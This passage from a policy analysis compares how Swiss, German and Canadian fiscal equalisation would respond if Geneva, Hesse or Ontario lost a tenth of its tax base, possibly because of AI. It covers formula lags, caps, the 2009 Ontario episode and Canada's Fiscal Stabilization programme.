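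A loss in year 0 therefore leaves Geneva's contribution unchanged until year 4, when the loss counts for one third because the average covers three tax years. It counts for two thirds in year 5 and in full from year 6. The system has no procedure for speeding this up when a canton gets into trouble.

### The test shock in Geneva

The 2026 tables contain enough data to rerun the formula with a smaller tax base for Geneva. If Geneva lost a tenth of its resource potential, its tax base would shrink by 2.7 billion francs, and at the standard rate it would lose about 795 million francs of revenue a year. The calculation below keeps everything else at its 2026 level, including other cantons' tax bases and the standard rate.

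| Year after the loss | Part of the loss counted | Geneva's index | Contribution (million francs) | Saving (million francs) | Share of the year's loss replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | none | 155.3 | 543 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | one third | 150.6 | 494 | 49 | 6% |
| 5 | two thirds | 145.9 | 444 | 99 | 12% |
| 6 and later | all | 141.1 | 395 | 148 | 19% |

Once the formula has caught up, the replacement share is 19 per cent. Over the first six years, Geneva would lose nearly 4.8 billion francs and save about 150 million, or 3 per cent of that loss.

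The final share is low because the contribution rate is low. In the invented example of Alder and Birch, equalisation closed 60 per cent of each region's distance from the average. A Swiss payer canton gives up only about 19 centimes of each franc of counted revenue above the average, because the Confederation covers most of the bill, so it can save only about 19 centimes when it loses a franc. For a canton below 70, however, the guarantee would make up nearly all of the loss, after the same delay.

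If every other canton stayed the same, Geneva's tax base would also have to shrink by 38 per cent before its index fell to 100 and it could begin to receive payments. Even then, the first payments would be as small as Vaud's.

Geneva's loss would also cost the poorer cantons money, as Alder's cost Birch, because it would lower the national average by 0.9 per cent. By year 6 they would together receive about 290 million francs a year less, roughly twice what Geneva would save. The Confederation would save about 175 million, and the other paying cantons would contribute about 30 million more. Vaud would rise above 100 and start paying again solely because Geneva had become poorer.

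AI would probably not hit Geneva alone, because Zurich is highly exposed too. If both cantons lost a tenth of their tax base, Geneva's contribution would settle at about 402 million francs, close to the 395 million above. Zurich would get back about 15 per cent of its loss. The recipient cantons would get about 940 million francs a year less, or 18 per cent of what they received in 2026, although their own tax bases had not shrunk. These figures assume that the law stays the same, which seems unlikely given the size of that loss.

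### Zurich's falling bill and Geneva's rising one

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, collapsed in March 2023. Zurich's net payment across all parts of the equalisation system was 462 million francs in 2024 and 419 million in 2025, according to the Eidgenössische Finanzverwaltung, and its 2026 table lists 391 million. At first, this decline looks like equalisation cushioning a banking canton.

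But the timing makes the bank's collapse a very unlikely cause. The 2026 payments are based on tax data from 2020 to 2022, so a loss of tax base after the collapse could not lower Zurich's bill before 2027. Only the much smaller payments for special burdens use later figures, such as population and social assistance in 2023. Zurich's counted tax base grew from 58.8 billion francs in 2020 to 63.2 billion in 2021 and 65.5 billion in 2022.

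Most of the relief in 2026 came from the treatment of profits. That year's average was the first based entirely on tax years with zeta weights. Zurich's counted profits per head were 33.5 per cent lower than in the 2025 calculation, compared with a fall of 20.8 per cent nationally, while its counted personal income per head rose by 2.8 per cent. Zurich paid less because the weights had changed; its firms were as profitable as before.

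The lag worked against Geneva in 2026, when tax year 2022 entered the average. In 2022 the canton's counted company profits per head had risen by 77 per cent, partly because of the gradual change in weights, and its whole tax base had grown from 26.3 billion francs to 31.9 billion. A canton collects the tax from such a year long before its equalisation contribution rises. In 2026 Geneva's index rose by more than 11 points, and its contribution to resource equalisation rose by 129 million francs to 543 million.

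By then the canton was short of money. SGB (2025), the Swiss trade union federation, compared the cantons' budgets for 2026 and found that Geneva planned the largest deficit, 409 million francs. The increase in Geneva's contribution equals nearly a third of that deficit.

| Geneva | Million francs |
|---|---|
| Counted tax base, tax year 2020 | 23,293 |
| Counted tax base, tax year 2021 | 26,297 |
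| Counted tax base, tax year 2022 | 31,855 |
| Contribution to resource equalisation, 2025 | 414 |
| Contribution to resource equalisation, 2026 | 543 |
| Planned budget deficit, 2026 | 409 |

A planned deficit is weaker evidence than a recorded fall in tax receipts, and spending may explain much of it. A careful finance minister could also have set aside part of the 2022 money, since the formula makes the later contribution predictable. Still, the canton paid its highest contribution, which reflected an earlier boom, just as its own budget went into deficit. A permanent loss of tax base would cause the same mismatch on a larger scale.

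Geneva's net payment will rise from 378 million francs in 2026 to 497 million in 2027, and the exceptional tax year 2022 will stay in the average used to calculate it until 2028. If a tenth of Geneva's tax base had disappeared in 2026, the canton would still have faced the full 2027 increase, and the loss would not have started to lower its contribution until 2030.

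## Germany: equalisation through the value added tax

Hesse, home to Frankfurt's banks, pays into German equalisation much as Geneva pays into the Swiss system. But if Hesse lost a tenth of its own tax revenue that counts towards equalisation, it would get back 58 per cent of the loss, compared with 19 per cent for Geneva. Most of the money would arrive in the same year as the loss.

Federal law sets nearly all the tax rates of Germany's sixteen Länder, but their tax bases differ. In 2025 their own tax revenue per head ranged from 54 per cent of the Länder average in Thuringia to 152 per cent in Hamburg. Since 2020, Germany has narrowed these gaps mainly by adjusting how it divides the value added tax (VAT), a tax on spending.

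VAT brought in 310.2 billion euros in 2025. The Bundesregierung (2026), Germany's federal government, reports that it kept 48.3 per cent and that municipalities received 2.8 per cent. The Länder got the other 48.8 per cent, or 151.5 billion. The law first distributes this amount among the Länder by population, at 1,815 euros per inhabitant. It then takes money from the shares of Länder with high fiscal capacity and adds it to the shares of the rest. This adjustment reduced Hesse's share from 11.4 billion euros to 7.4 billion and raised Saxony's from 7.3 billion to 10.8 billion.

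Dividing VAT revenue by population already protects a region whose residents start spending less. If VAT paid in Hesse fell by 100 million euros, the Länder together would lose about 45 million, and Hesse would lose 3.4 million of that. The test shock therefore leaves VAT unchanged and applies to the taxes that Hesse depends on.

### The formula

The first step is to measure each Land's fiscal capacity, which has three main parts:

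fiscal capacity = the Land's own taxes + its VAT share by population + 75 per cent of its municipalities' taxes

The Land's own taxes include its shares of income and corporation tax, and others such as inheritance tax. The formula counts the income and corporation tax that the Land actually receives, so Germany needs no equivalent of the Swiss factor that scales down company profits. If wages in Hesse turned into profits and yielded less tax, its fiscal capacity would fall by the amount of tax lost. For taxes whose rates vary, such as local business tax and property tax, the formula uses average rates. Before the comparison, a Land whose taxes grew faster than average may leave out 12 per cent of the excess, a small premium to encourage tax collection.

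The second step is to calculate a reference amount, which is the fiscal capacity the Land would have if it matched the national average per head. Berlin, Hamburg and Bremen, which are both cities and Länder, count as if they had 135 per cent of their population, because lawmakers assume that big cities cost more to run. Berlin's own taxes per head are 5 per cent above the average, but its fiscal capacity is only 77 per cent of its reference amount, partly because of this weighting.

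The adjustment to the VAT share then follows from one line:

adjustment = 63 per cent × (reference amount − fiscal capacity)

The result is negative for a Land above the average. Because the same rate applies on both sides, the deductions always equal the additions.

If a Land is still below 99.75 per cent of its reference amount after the VAT adjustment, the federal government pays it 80 per cent of the gap to that level under the equalisation law, the *Gesetz über den Finanzausgleich zwischen Bund und Ländern*. These general top-ups came to 8.8 billion euros in 2025. Other federal payments, made to compensate for burdens such as weak municipal tax revenue and the fixed costs of running a small Land, added 2.5 billion.

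| 2025 | Fiscal capacity, % of reference amount | VAT adjustment (million euros) | General top-up (million euros) | Fiscal capacity afterwards, % of reference amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bavaria | 123.9 | −11,660 | 0 | 108.9 |
| Hesse | 117.3 | −4,003 | 0 | 106.4 |
| Baden-Württemberg | 109.7 | −4,006 | 0 | 103.6 |
| Hamburg | 103.6 | −331 | 0 | 101.3 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 98.5 | +1,016 | 267 | 99.7 |
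| Berlin | 77.0 | +4,223 | 1,926 | 98.1 |
| Thuringia | 71.3 | +2,208 | 1,013 | 97.7 |
| Bremen | 70.8 | +1,021 | 469 | 97.6 |

The adjustments moved 20.0 billion euros in 2025, up from 14.8 billion in 2020. Only four Länder paid, and Bavaria, which is challenging the system in court, paid 58 per cent of the total. Bavaria gave up 880 euros per inhabitant and Hesse 638. The finance ministry's account of the year, *Der bundesstaatliche Finanzausgleich im Jahr 2025* (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2026), shows that all twelve recipients also qualified for general top-ups.

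### Paying in the same year

Germany starts with an estimate and corrects it as revenue comes in, while Switzerland waits four years for tax data. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Erste Verordnung zur Durchführung des Finanzausgleichsgesetzes im Ausgleichsjahr 2026* (2026) sets the provisional payments for 2026. The ministry applied the formula to revenue from October 2024 to September 2025 and calculated a contribution of 3.6 billion euros for Hesse.

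Hesse pays this sum out of the VAT it collects, not as a separate transfer. Its tax offices pass part of the VAT to the federal government, normally within one working day. For 2026 the ministry set that part at 75.5 per cent for Hesse and 84.5 per cent for Bavaria, above the federal government's basic share of 52.8 per cent. Five eastern Länder pass on nothing and also receive monthly payments, which for Thuringia are 168 million euros.

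Every quarter, the ministry replaces the estimates with actual revenue and settles the difference, and it makes a final settlement after the end of the year. If Hesse's income tax fell in January, its contribution would start to fall with the first quarterly settlement, though Hesse would have to cover the gap until then.

In Germany, a state's contribution can rise in the same year as its revenue. Bavaria's inheritance tax receipts jumped from 2.7 billion euros in 2024 to 6.6 billion in 2025, and its contribution rose by 1.9 billion that year. This is close to the increase of about 2.1 billion that the formula implies from the inheritance tax alone. In Geneva, by contrast, the exceptional profits of 2022 did not raise the contribution until 2026.

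Bavaria had contributed 6.7 billion euros by the end of June, according to the Bundesregierung's *Strukturen und möglicher Reformbedarf beim Finanzkraftausgleich* (2025), a reply to questions in parliament. Its contribution reached 11.7 billion by December, so it paid only about 5 billion in the second half of the year.

### The test shock in Hesse

Hesse's own counted revenue in 2025 was 31.6 billion euros, made up of its own taxes and 75 per cent of its municipalities' taxes. The calculation below removes a tenth of that, 3.16 billion euros, from the 2025 figures and leaves VAT, the premium and the revenue of all other Länder unchanged.

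| Million euros | 2025 | After the loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse's own taxes | 21,462 | 19,316 | −2,146 |
| Municipal taxes, at 75 per cent | 10,166 | 9,149 | −1,017 |
| VAT share by population, less the premium | 11,382 | 11,382 | 0 |
| Fiscal capacity | 43,009 | 39,846 | −3,163 |
| Reference amount | 36,655 | 36,423 | −232 |
| Excess over the reference amount | 6,354 | 3,423 | −2,931 |
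| Contribution, 63 per cent of the excess | 4,003 | 2,156 | −1,847 |
| Left after the contribution | 39,006 | 37,690 | −1,316 |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the sums.)

Hesse has 7.3 per cent of the weighted population, so its loss lowers the national average and with it the reference amount. Hesse's contribution falls by 1,847 million euros, or 58 per cent of the loss. The simple formula from the Alder and Birch example gives the same answer, since 63 per cent × (1 − 0.073) is 58 per cent.

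This share is slightly too high because the formula counts only three quarters of municipal taxes. The municipalities would lose about 1,356 million euros rather than 1,017 million, so Hesse and its municipalities would get back 53 per cent of the full loss of 3.5 billion. The relief goes to the Land's budget, so Frankfurt would recover some of its lost business tax only if the Land passed money on.

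Business and property taxes also enter the formula with a delay. The ministry divides the national revenue from these taxes among the Länder in proportion to their latest known tax bases. For the final settlement of 2009, it used the bases of 2008. These taxes make up about a fifth of Hesse's own counted revenue. If the loss hit all taxes equally and the ministry still used the previous year's bases, Hesse would recover a little under half of the loss in year 0 and 58 per cent from year 1.

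Hesse would remain a payer after the test shock. Like Alder, it would stop paying and become better off inside the scheme only after a large loss, about 22 per cent of its own counted revenue. Geneva would have to lose 38 per cent of its tax base before it stopped paying. Once Hesse's losses passed 22 per cent, it would receive additions to its VAT share and soon federal top-ups, which together would replace about 86 cents of each further euro lost. If Hesse lost 30 per cent of its own counted revenue, the overall replacement share would be 65 per cent.

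Some of the loss would fall outside Hesse from the start. In the year to September 2025, employers there deducted 29.7 billion euros of wage tax, of which 1.9 billion went to other Länder because the authorities allocate the tax by where employees live. Other Länder received a much larger share of the tax on interest and capital gains, which banks withhold for customers all over the country. Hesse collected 12.5 billion euros of this tax, and 9.9 billion of it went to other Länder.

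### Who would bear Hesse's loss

The other Länder would pay for all of Hesse's saving. Bavaria's contribution would rise by about 308 million euros, Baden-Württemberg's by 261 million and Hamburg's by 59 million. The twelve recipients would get 1,219 million less through the VAT adjustment.

Federal top-ups would also shrink, by about 569 million euros in total, because Hesse's loss would lower the national average that determines them. North Rhine-Westphalia's top-up would fall from 267 million euros to about 72 million.

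| Who bears Hesse's loss | Million euros |
|---|---|
| Hesse itself | 1,316 |
| The three other payer Länder | 628 |
| The twelve recipient Länder | 1,788 |
| Federal government | −569 |
| Total | 3,163 |

The recipients would together lose more than Hesse, and the federal government would save money on equalisation. It would also lose its share of the income tax that Hesse's residents no longer paid, so its budget would probably not gain overall. The formula does not require it to use the saving to help the Länder.

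As with Geneva and Zurich, the result depends on how many other Länder are hit. The next table applies the loss of a tenth of own counted revenue to more Länder at once, with VAT still unchanged.

| Länder that lose a tenth | Hesse's saving (million euros) | Share of Hesse's loss replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse only | 1,847 | 58% |
| All four payers | 1,221 | 39% |
| All sixteen | 381 | 12% |

Hesse would still recover 12 per cent in the last case because it has more revenue of its own to lose per head than the average Land. In the second case, North Rhine-Westphalia would go from receiving 1.0 billion euros to paying about 1.2 billion, even though its own tax revenue had not fallen. A shock that hit only the richest Länder would quickly pass to a Land that has slightly less than average today.

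### Berlin's stronger protection

A recipient state such as Berlin is in a much better position than Hesse. Berlin's own counted revenue was 15.7 billion euros in 2025, so the test shock would cost it 1.57 billion. If the national average did not move, the VAT adjustment would replace 63 per cent of this loss. The top-up would then cover 80 per cent of the rest, bringing the total replaced to 92.6 per cent.

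The average would fall, though, because Berlin has 5.8 per cent of the weighted population. With the lower average, Berlin's VAT addition would rise by 932 million euros and its general top-up by 438 million. Together they would replace 87 per cent of the loss, or 79 per cent if municipal taxes count in full. The federal government would pay nearly a third of the relief.

| Test shock | Hesse | Berlin |
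|---|---|---|
| Loss of own counted revenue (million euros) | 3,163 | 1,570 |
| Change in the VAT adjustment (million euros) | +1,847 | +932 |
| Change in the general top-up (million euros) | 0 | +438 |
| Replacement share | 58% | 87% |
| Replacement share with municipal taxes counted in full | 53% | 79% |

Germany therefore protects poorer Länder best, as Switzerland does with its guarantee for cantons below 70. A region that had grown rich on professional services would start with weaker protection and qualify for stronger protection only after a severe loss.

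### Baden-Württemberg in 2009

The financial crisis is a partial test of these calculations. Baden-Württemberg, which exports cars and machinery, was a large payer when the recession began. According to the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Zweite Verordnung zur Durchführung des Finanzausgleichsgesetzes im Ausgleichsjahr 2009* (2010), the Land's own taxes fell by 16 per cent, from 1,776 euros per head in 2008 to 1,493 in 2009. This drop is larger than the test shock, although the measure leaves out municipal taxes. The average across all Länder fell by 11 per cent, from 1,467 euros to 1,302.

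The rules were different then. André Heinemann (2021) of the University of Bremen notes that the flat 63 per cent rate replaced a scale with three steps. The old formula also counted only 64 per cent of municipal taxes, and the richer Länder paid contributions directly rather than receiving less VAT. Baden-Württemberg contributed 1,488 million euros for 2009. A comparison with Bavaria, which was somewhat richer, suggests that the old scale took about 74 cents of each extra euro in this range, compared with 63 now.

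If Baden-Württemberg's own taxes had fallen only as fast as the average, it would have had about 0.9 billion euros more revenue and would have contributed about 2.1 billion euros instead of 1.5 billion. The scheme therefore replaced roughly 0.6 billion of the 0.9 billion shortfall, or a little under two thirds. This is close to what the formula predicts once Baden-Württemberg's own effect on the average is included, as expected, because the estimate uses the same scale.

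Baden-Württemberg's own taxes fell by about 3.0 billion euros. Equalisation gave no relief for 2.1 billion of this, which matched the national decline, because the other Länder were getting poorer too. The relief of 0.6 billion therefore covered only about a fifth of the total fall. The exact share is uncertain, because municipal taxes would add to both the loss and the relief.

The accounts are better evidence on speed, because they record what the Länder paid and received. Baden-Württemberg had provisionally paid too much for 2009, and the interim settlements returned 1,449 million euros to it. That sum corrects both its VAT share and its equalisation contribution, so only part of it is relief from equalisation. When the ministry drew up the final settlement in September 2010, Baden-Württemberg was owed only another 20 million euros, and the last payments among all sixteen Länder totalled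 59 million.

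## Canada: Equalization and Ontario's fall in 2009

Ontario has about 39 per cent of the people in Canada's ten provinces. If it lost a tenth of its own revenue that Canada's Equalization programme counts, the programme would eventually replace about 42 per cent of the loss, compared with 58 per cent for Hesse and 19 per cent for Geneva. No province pays into the programme, but Ottawa fixes the total in advance, so five poorer provinces would bear the whole cost of helping Ontario. Ontario has already become a recipient once, in 2009, and that episode shows how Ottawa reacted.

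### The formula

Under the *Federal-Provincial Fiscal Arrangements Act* (Minister of Justice, 1985), the finance ministry applies a separate national average rate to each of four groups of taxes (personal income, business income, consumption and property), so wages and profits count at different rates, as in Switzerland. Canada counts municipal property taxes in full as provincial revenue, whereas Germany counts three quarters of municipal taxes.

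Ottawa then compares each province with the average of all ten:

payment per head = (average tax capacity − province's tax capacity) + 50 per cent × (average resource revenue − province's resource revenue)

Resource revenue, such as oil royalties and the profits of public power companies, is counted at its actual amount because there is no obvious tax base to measure. A province can also choose to leave it out, and automatically gets whichever calculation pays more. If the result is negative, the province neither receives nor owes anything.

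The treatment of resources matters a great deal, as the tax bases in the Macdonald-Laurier Institute's *Rebalancing Canada* (2026) show.

| Per head, 2024-25, national average = 100 | Four taxes together | Natural resources |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 115.9 | 46.8 |
| Alberta | 115.8 | 568.5 |
| Ontario | 104.3 | 3.0 |
| Quebec | 87.6 | 50.2 |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 77.4 | 376.4 |
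| Prince Edward Island | 68.1 | 0.1 |

Newfoundland and Labrador has a weak tax base and a lot of oil. If the formula ignored the oil, Equalization could leave the province better off than Ontario, which receives little or nothing. To prevent this, a cap normally stops any recipient from ending up with more per head, counting all its resource revenue, than the poorest province that does not qualify. Lévesque (2024), a former federal official who once ran the programme, calculates in *Not all quiet on the equalization front in Canada* that the cap cut Newfoundland and Labrador's payment for 2024-25 from 2,233 to 474 dollars per head. The province went to court over the formula in 2024, but a new government dropped the case in the summer of 2026, according to VOCM (2026), a local radio station.

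### Two years behind

Canada bases equalization payments on a weighted average of three past fiscal years, which run from April to March, so any help is delayed. If a province loses revenue in year 0, its payments do not change until year 2, when half of the loss counts. Three quarters of the loss counts in year 3 and all of it in year 4. Geneva's contribution would only start to change in year 4.

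### A total fixed in advance

Under the rules described so far, the programme works like the vertical scheme in the Alder and Birch example. A final rule, in force since 2009, sets total payments regardless of how large the gaps are.

The equalization total starts from a base of 14.185 billion dollars and grows each year at the three-year average growth rate of Canada's gross domestic product (GDP), before adjusting for inflation. The Government of Canada's *Major federal transfers* puts the total at 27.16 billion for 2026-27, an average growth of about 3.9 per cent a year. Quebec receives 13.9 billion of this.

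Ottawa adjusts every recipient's payment by the same amount per head, down if the formula produces more than the total available and up if it produces less. When there is extra money, a province that does not qualify also gets a share if it would otherwise fall behind the best-off recipient. Ontario therefore receives 406 million dollars in 2026-27, about 26 dollars per head, although its fiscal capacity is too high for an ordinary payment.

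Tombe (2021), in *A New Tool to Understand Equalization Payments in Canada*, worked out what each rule did to the total for 2021-22.

| Rule, added one after another | Total (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| Fill every gap to the average, all revenue counted | 20.7 |
| Average three years instead of using the latest | 20.9 |
| Count only half of resource revenue | 20.5 |
| Let each province choose half or none | 21.6 |
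| Apply the cap on recipients | 20.4 |
| Apply the growth rule | 20.9 |

In that year the growth rule added 513 million dollars to payments. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute paper, also by Tombe, estimates that the rule cut payments by 16.7 billion dollars between 2009 and 2017 and has added 10.5 billion since 2018. The Fraser Institute's *Equalization reform intended to restrain costs has actually resulted in $10.5 billion* (2026) gives the same figure for the increase and calls it a design flaw. Provinces' fiscal capacities began to converge around 2015, after the price of oil fell, and a rule designed to limit payments as gaps widened came to set a minimum for them instead.

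Economists with quite different politics want to abolish the rule. Lévesque is one of them, and *Canada's Equalization Program* (2020), published by the Montreal research institute IRPP, lists removing it among the worthwhile changes. But Ottawa renewed the formula unchanged in 2018 and made only minor technical changes in 2023. The current law runs until March 2029.

### Ontario becomes a recipient

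Ontario had never received Equalization before April 2009. For most of the programme's history, poorer provinces had compared themselves with it. Ontario's first payment, for 2009-10, was 347 million dollars, or about 27 dollars per head.

The financial crisis cannot have made Ontario an equalization recipient in 2009-10, because the payment for that year used data from 2005-06, 2006-07 and 2007-08. The last of those years ended in March 2008, before the worst of the crisis. Lehman Brothers failed that September, and the carmakers General Motors and Chrysler, large employers in Ontario, went bankrupt the following spring. Similarly, the collapse of Credit Suisse cannot explain Zurich's lower bill in 2026.

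A better explanation is that Ontario's factories had been losing jobs for several years, as rising oil prices pushed up the Canadian dollar and made exports more expensive. Higher oil prices also made Alberta richer, and a province can fall below the average because others get richer.

A 2007 change to the formula also helped Ontario qualify. For many years Ottawa had compared provinces with the average of Ontario, Quebec, Manitoba, British Columbia and Saskatchewan, which left out Alberta and its oil. The reform replaced this with the average of all ten provinces. On 2024-25 figures, returning to the five-province average would cut average resource revenue by about two thirds, and Ontario, which has almost no resource revenue, would look much better off by comparison. The officials who prepared the reform expected Ontario to stay just above the qualifying threshold for the foreseeable future,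 but according to Lévesque it qualified as early as 2008.

The crisis affected later payments. Ontario received 972 million dollars in 2010-11, the first year in which payments were based on data from 2008-09, then 2.2 billion in 2011-12 and 3.3 billion in 2012-13. The payment peaked about four years after the crash, when Ontario's economy was already growing again.

Ottawa announced the growth rule in November 2008, and Parliament passed it early in 2009, just before Ontario's first payment. The government said it wanted to control the cost. Ontario's size supports this explanation, because each dollar per head that the province falls short costs about 16 million dollars at today's population, compared with less than 200,000 for Prince Edward Island. But the timing also suggests that Ottawa had Ontario in mind. *Canada's Equalization Formula* (Feehan 2014) finds the decision understandable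 as cost control but argues that it defied the purpose of equalisation. Without the rule, Ontario and the other recipients would have received much more.

Ontario probably lost the most from the cuts, because they were equal per head and Ontario has about 56 per cent of the population of the six provinces that then received equalization. Its share of the 16.7 billion dollars cut by 2017 would be roughly 9 billion.

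Parliament also rewrote the cap in 2009. Under the original rule, Ontario's move into the recipient group would have left a richer province as the benchmark, and oil-producing recipients could have risen above Ontario. The new cap limits each recipient to the recipients' average whenever provinces with at least half of the population qualify, which in practice means whenever Ontario does. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Evidence* (2026) records William Robson of the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, telling MPs that some provisions exist to stop certain provinces from becoming recipients when the formula would otherwise make them eligible.

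The other recipients needed help to adjust to Ontario's arrival. The Act as published by the Minister of Justice lists extra payments to Quebec, Manitoba, Nova Scotia, New Brunswick and Prince Edward Island from 2010-11 to 2013-14. These payments totalled 2.2 billion dollars and kept the provinces' main federal transfers from falling year to year. Ottawa thus paid some of the cost of the adjustment, but only for four years.

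Ontario's payments had shrunk to 1.4 billion dollars by 2017-18. They stopped after 2018-19 and resumed in 2023-24.

### The test shock in Ontario

Ontario's tax base is 4 per cent above the average, but the province has so little resource revenue that it stands almost exactly at the threshold for equalization payments. The calculation below uses the 2024-25 tax bases and derives populations from the Government of Canada's transfer figures. Average revenue per head comes from Lévesque's figures for 2024-25 payments, which were 10,834 dollars from taxes and 857 dollars from resources. The calculation raises both amounts by 7.5 per cent, the growth in total payments since then.

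This simplified version comes within 3 per cent of the actual 2026-27 payments to each of the five provinces that have always received payments. It is less accurate for provinces near the cutoff, giving Ontario 568 million dollars instead of 406 million, and Newfoundland and Labrador nothing instead of 182 million.

In this version, Ontario's tax capacity is 501 dollars per head above the average. Half of its shortfall in resource revenue offsets 446 dollars of that, which leaves Ontario 55 dollars per head too high to receive an ordinary payment.

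The test shock removes a tenth of Ontario's tax capacity, which is 1,215 dollars per head or 19.1 billion dollars a year. Because Ontario is so large, its loss also lowers the national average by 476 dollars per head, so Ontario falls by only 739 dollars relative to the average. The first 55 dollars of that fall bring no payment, so Ontario qualifies for 684 dollars per head, or 10.8 billion in total, which would be 56 per cent of the loss.

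Adding Ontario's claim to the others brings the formula's total to 31.2 billion dollars, 4 billion more than the fixed amount. To get back to 27.16 billion, Ottawa would cut every recipient province's payment by 142 dollars per resident. Ontario would still receive 8.5 billion.

| Year after the loss | Part of the loss counted | Ontario's payment (billion dollars) | Increase (billion dollars) | Share of the year's loss replaced |
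|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | none | 0.6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | half | 4.3 | 3.8 | 20% |
| 3 | three quarters | 6.4 | 5.9 | 31% |
| 4 and later | all | 8.5 | 8.0 | 42% |

Over the first six years Ontario would lose 115 billion dollars and get back about 26 billion, or 22 per cent. Its other main federal transfers, which provide 29.3 billion dollars a year for health and social programmes, would not rise in response because Ottawa allocates them almost entirely by population.

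Every dollar of Ontario's increase would come from the five provinces that already depend on Equalization.

| Million dollars a year | Before the loss | Once the loss counts in full | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 568 | 8,537 | +7,969 |
| Quebec | 13,723 | 8,068 | −5,655 |
| Manitoba | 5,175 | 4,219 | −956 |
| Nova Scotia | 3,510 | 2,816 | −694 |
| New Brunswick | 3,447 | 2,899 | −549 |
| Prince Edward Island | 737 | 622 | −115 |
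| Total | 27,160 | 27,160 | 0 |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the sums.)

Quebec would lose 41 per cent of its payment, and the four smaller provinces between 16 and 20 per cent, although their tax bases had not changed. Abolishing the growth rule would help Ontario more than the other five provinces. Ontario would then keep the full 10.8 billion dollars, but the others would still receive 5.8 billion less than the formula would pay them today without the rule, because the average would fall closer to their level.

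The Macdonald-Laurier Institute paper gives an example of the same mechanism in reverse. If Quebec raised its electricity prices by two cents, its public power company would earn more, and Quebec's payment would fall by 2.7 billion dollars. Ottawa would save nothing, and about 2 billion would go to Ontario and 200 million to Manitoba.

The fixed total also matters when several provinces lose revenue at once. In Germany, Hesse's protection would fall from 58 to 39 per cent if all four payer Länder lost a tenth of their revenue. Ontario would still recover 42 per cent of its loss if Alberta and British Columbia lost the same share of their revenue. Once Ontario qualifies, its payment depends on how it compares with the other recipients and on the size of the total, neither of which the richer provinces affect directly. If all ten provinces lost a tenth, Ontario would remain just above the line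 and recover about 9 per cent, through its share of a larger top-up.

These results assume that the total keeps its 2026-27 value. The total would grow more slowly if the shock lowered Canada's GDP, of which Ontario is a large part. But AI might instead raise output while income shifted from wages to profits, and the total could then grow faster while Ontario's revenue fell.

Ontario also does well in this test because it starts so close to the threshold for receiving payments. British Columbia, with a tax base 16 per cent above the average, would get nothing after losing a tenth of its revenue. It would have to lose about 14 per cent before it qualified, and Equalization would replace none of that 14 per cent.

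## Canada: Fiscal Stabilization and Alberta's oil losses

After a sudden loss of revenue, Equalization would give Ontario nothing for two years and British Columbia nothing at all. Canada also has a programme called Fiscal Stabilization, which pays a province when its revenue drops sharply from one year to the next. Any province can claim, however rich it is, and Ottawa pays out of federal taxes. Of the systems described here, this is the closest to insurance against a regional revenue collapse. But if Ontario suddenly lost a tenth of its counted revenue, the programme would replace about a quarter of the first year's loss and nothing after that.

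Ottawa has rarely had to pay much under Fiscal Stabilization. Payments since the programme began in 1967 total nearly 3.2 billion dollars, according to the Government of Canada's *Fiscal Stabilization Program* (2023). That is less than an eighth of what Equalization pays in a single year.

### What counts as a sharp fall

Parliament has changed the program's terms several times. MacPhee and Perrault (2021) trace the changes in *Assessing the Insurance Properties of the Fiscal Stabilization Program*, a report for the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who analyses federal finances for MPs. At first, Ottawa covered any fall in a province's revenue beyond 5 per cent. From 1972 it covered the whole of any fall. In 1977 it began treating natural resource revenue separately, covering only the part of a fall beyond 50 per cent, and in 1987 it limited payments to 60 dollars per resident. The 5 per cent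 threshold for other revenue returned in 1995, and the rules stayed the same for the next 25 years.

The current formula starts from ordinary revenue, which means everything the programme counts apart from natural resources:

payment = 95 per cent of last year's ordinary revenue − this year's ordinary revenue + resource adjustment

Ordinary revenue consists mainly of income and sales taxes, and the Act adds the province's Equalization payment. It leaves out municipal property taxes, which Equalization counts. The resource adjustment depends on changes in revenue such as oil royalties. Suppose a province's ordinary revenue falls from 1,000 to 920. The first part of the formula gives 950 − 920 = 30, and the table shows how resource revenue changes the result.

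| Resource revenue | Adjustment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 200 to 80 (more than half) | 100 − 80 = +20 | 50 |
| Falls from 200 to 150 | 0 | 30 |
| Rises from 200 to 220 | 190 − 220 = −30 | 0 |

A province receives a smaller stabilization payment if its royalties rise while its tax revenue falls, and it receives nothing for lost royalties unless they drop by more than half.

The finance minister also removes the effect of any changes the province has made to its own taxes. If Ontario raised its income tax to fill a gap, the extra revenue would not reduce its payment, and a province that cut taxes could not claim for the lost revenue.

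### The limit per resident

The 60-dollar limit stayed fixed for more than three decades. The Fraser Institute's *Canada’s stabilization program overdue for a rethink* traces the figure to the approximate amount British Columbia received in the early 1980s, and notes that inflation had since halved its value.

In 2020 Ottawa nearly tripled the limit. It now starts from a 2018 base of 166 dollars, rises with Canada's GDP per head and cannot fall in a recession. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Fiscal Stabilization Program* (2021) puts it at 169.82 dollars for both 2019-20 and 2020-21, and MacPhee and Perrault projected 195 dollars for 2024. The current limit is probably a little over 200 dollars, since Government of Canada transfer figures show that the Equalization total, which follows GDP, has grown by 37 per cent since 2019-20, while the population has grown by about 12 per cent.

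If the formula gives a province more than the limit, the minister may lend it the difference, interest-free, to be repaid in 60 monthly instalments. MacPhee and Perrault found no record of any province ever receiving such a loan.

### Claiming the money

A province must apply by the end of the following fiscal year. Under the Department of Justice Canada's *Federal-Provincial Fiscal Arrangements Regulations, 2007* (2007), it can ask for an advance once it has five months of revenue data. The minister makes the final calculation within 21 months of the end of the year.

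The final figure takes so long partly because the programme counts income tax when the tax authorities assess it. For fiscal year 2026-27, it counts the income tax assessed in calendar year 2027, most of which will be on 2026 income.

### Alberta's two oil slumps

Alberta depends heavily on oil, and its claims after the price collapsed in 2014 and 2015 show how little the old limit covered. The province's revenue fell by 7 billion dollars in 2015-16, according to the Alberta Chambers of Commerce's *Fiscal Stabilization* (2022). Alberta applied in February 2016, before the fiscal year had ended, and the federal government announced an advance of 251.4 million dollars that same month, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Minister Morneau Announces $250 Million Stabilization Payment to Alberta* (2016). The advance was the most the law allowed, but it replaced less than 4 per cent of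 the loss.

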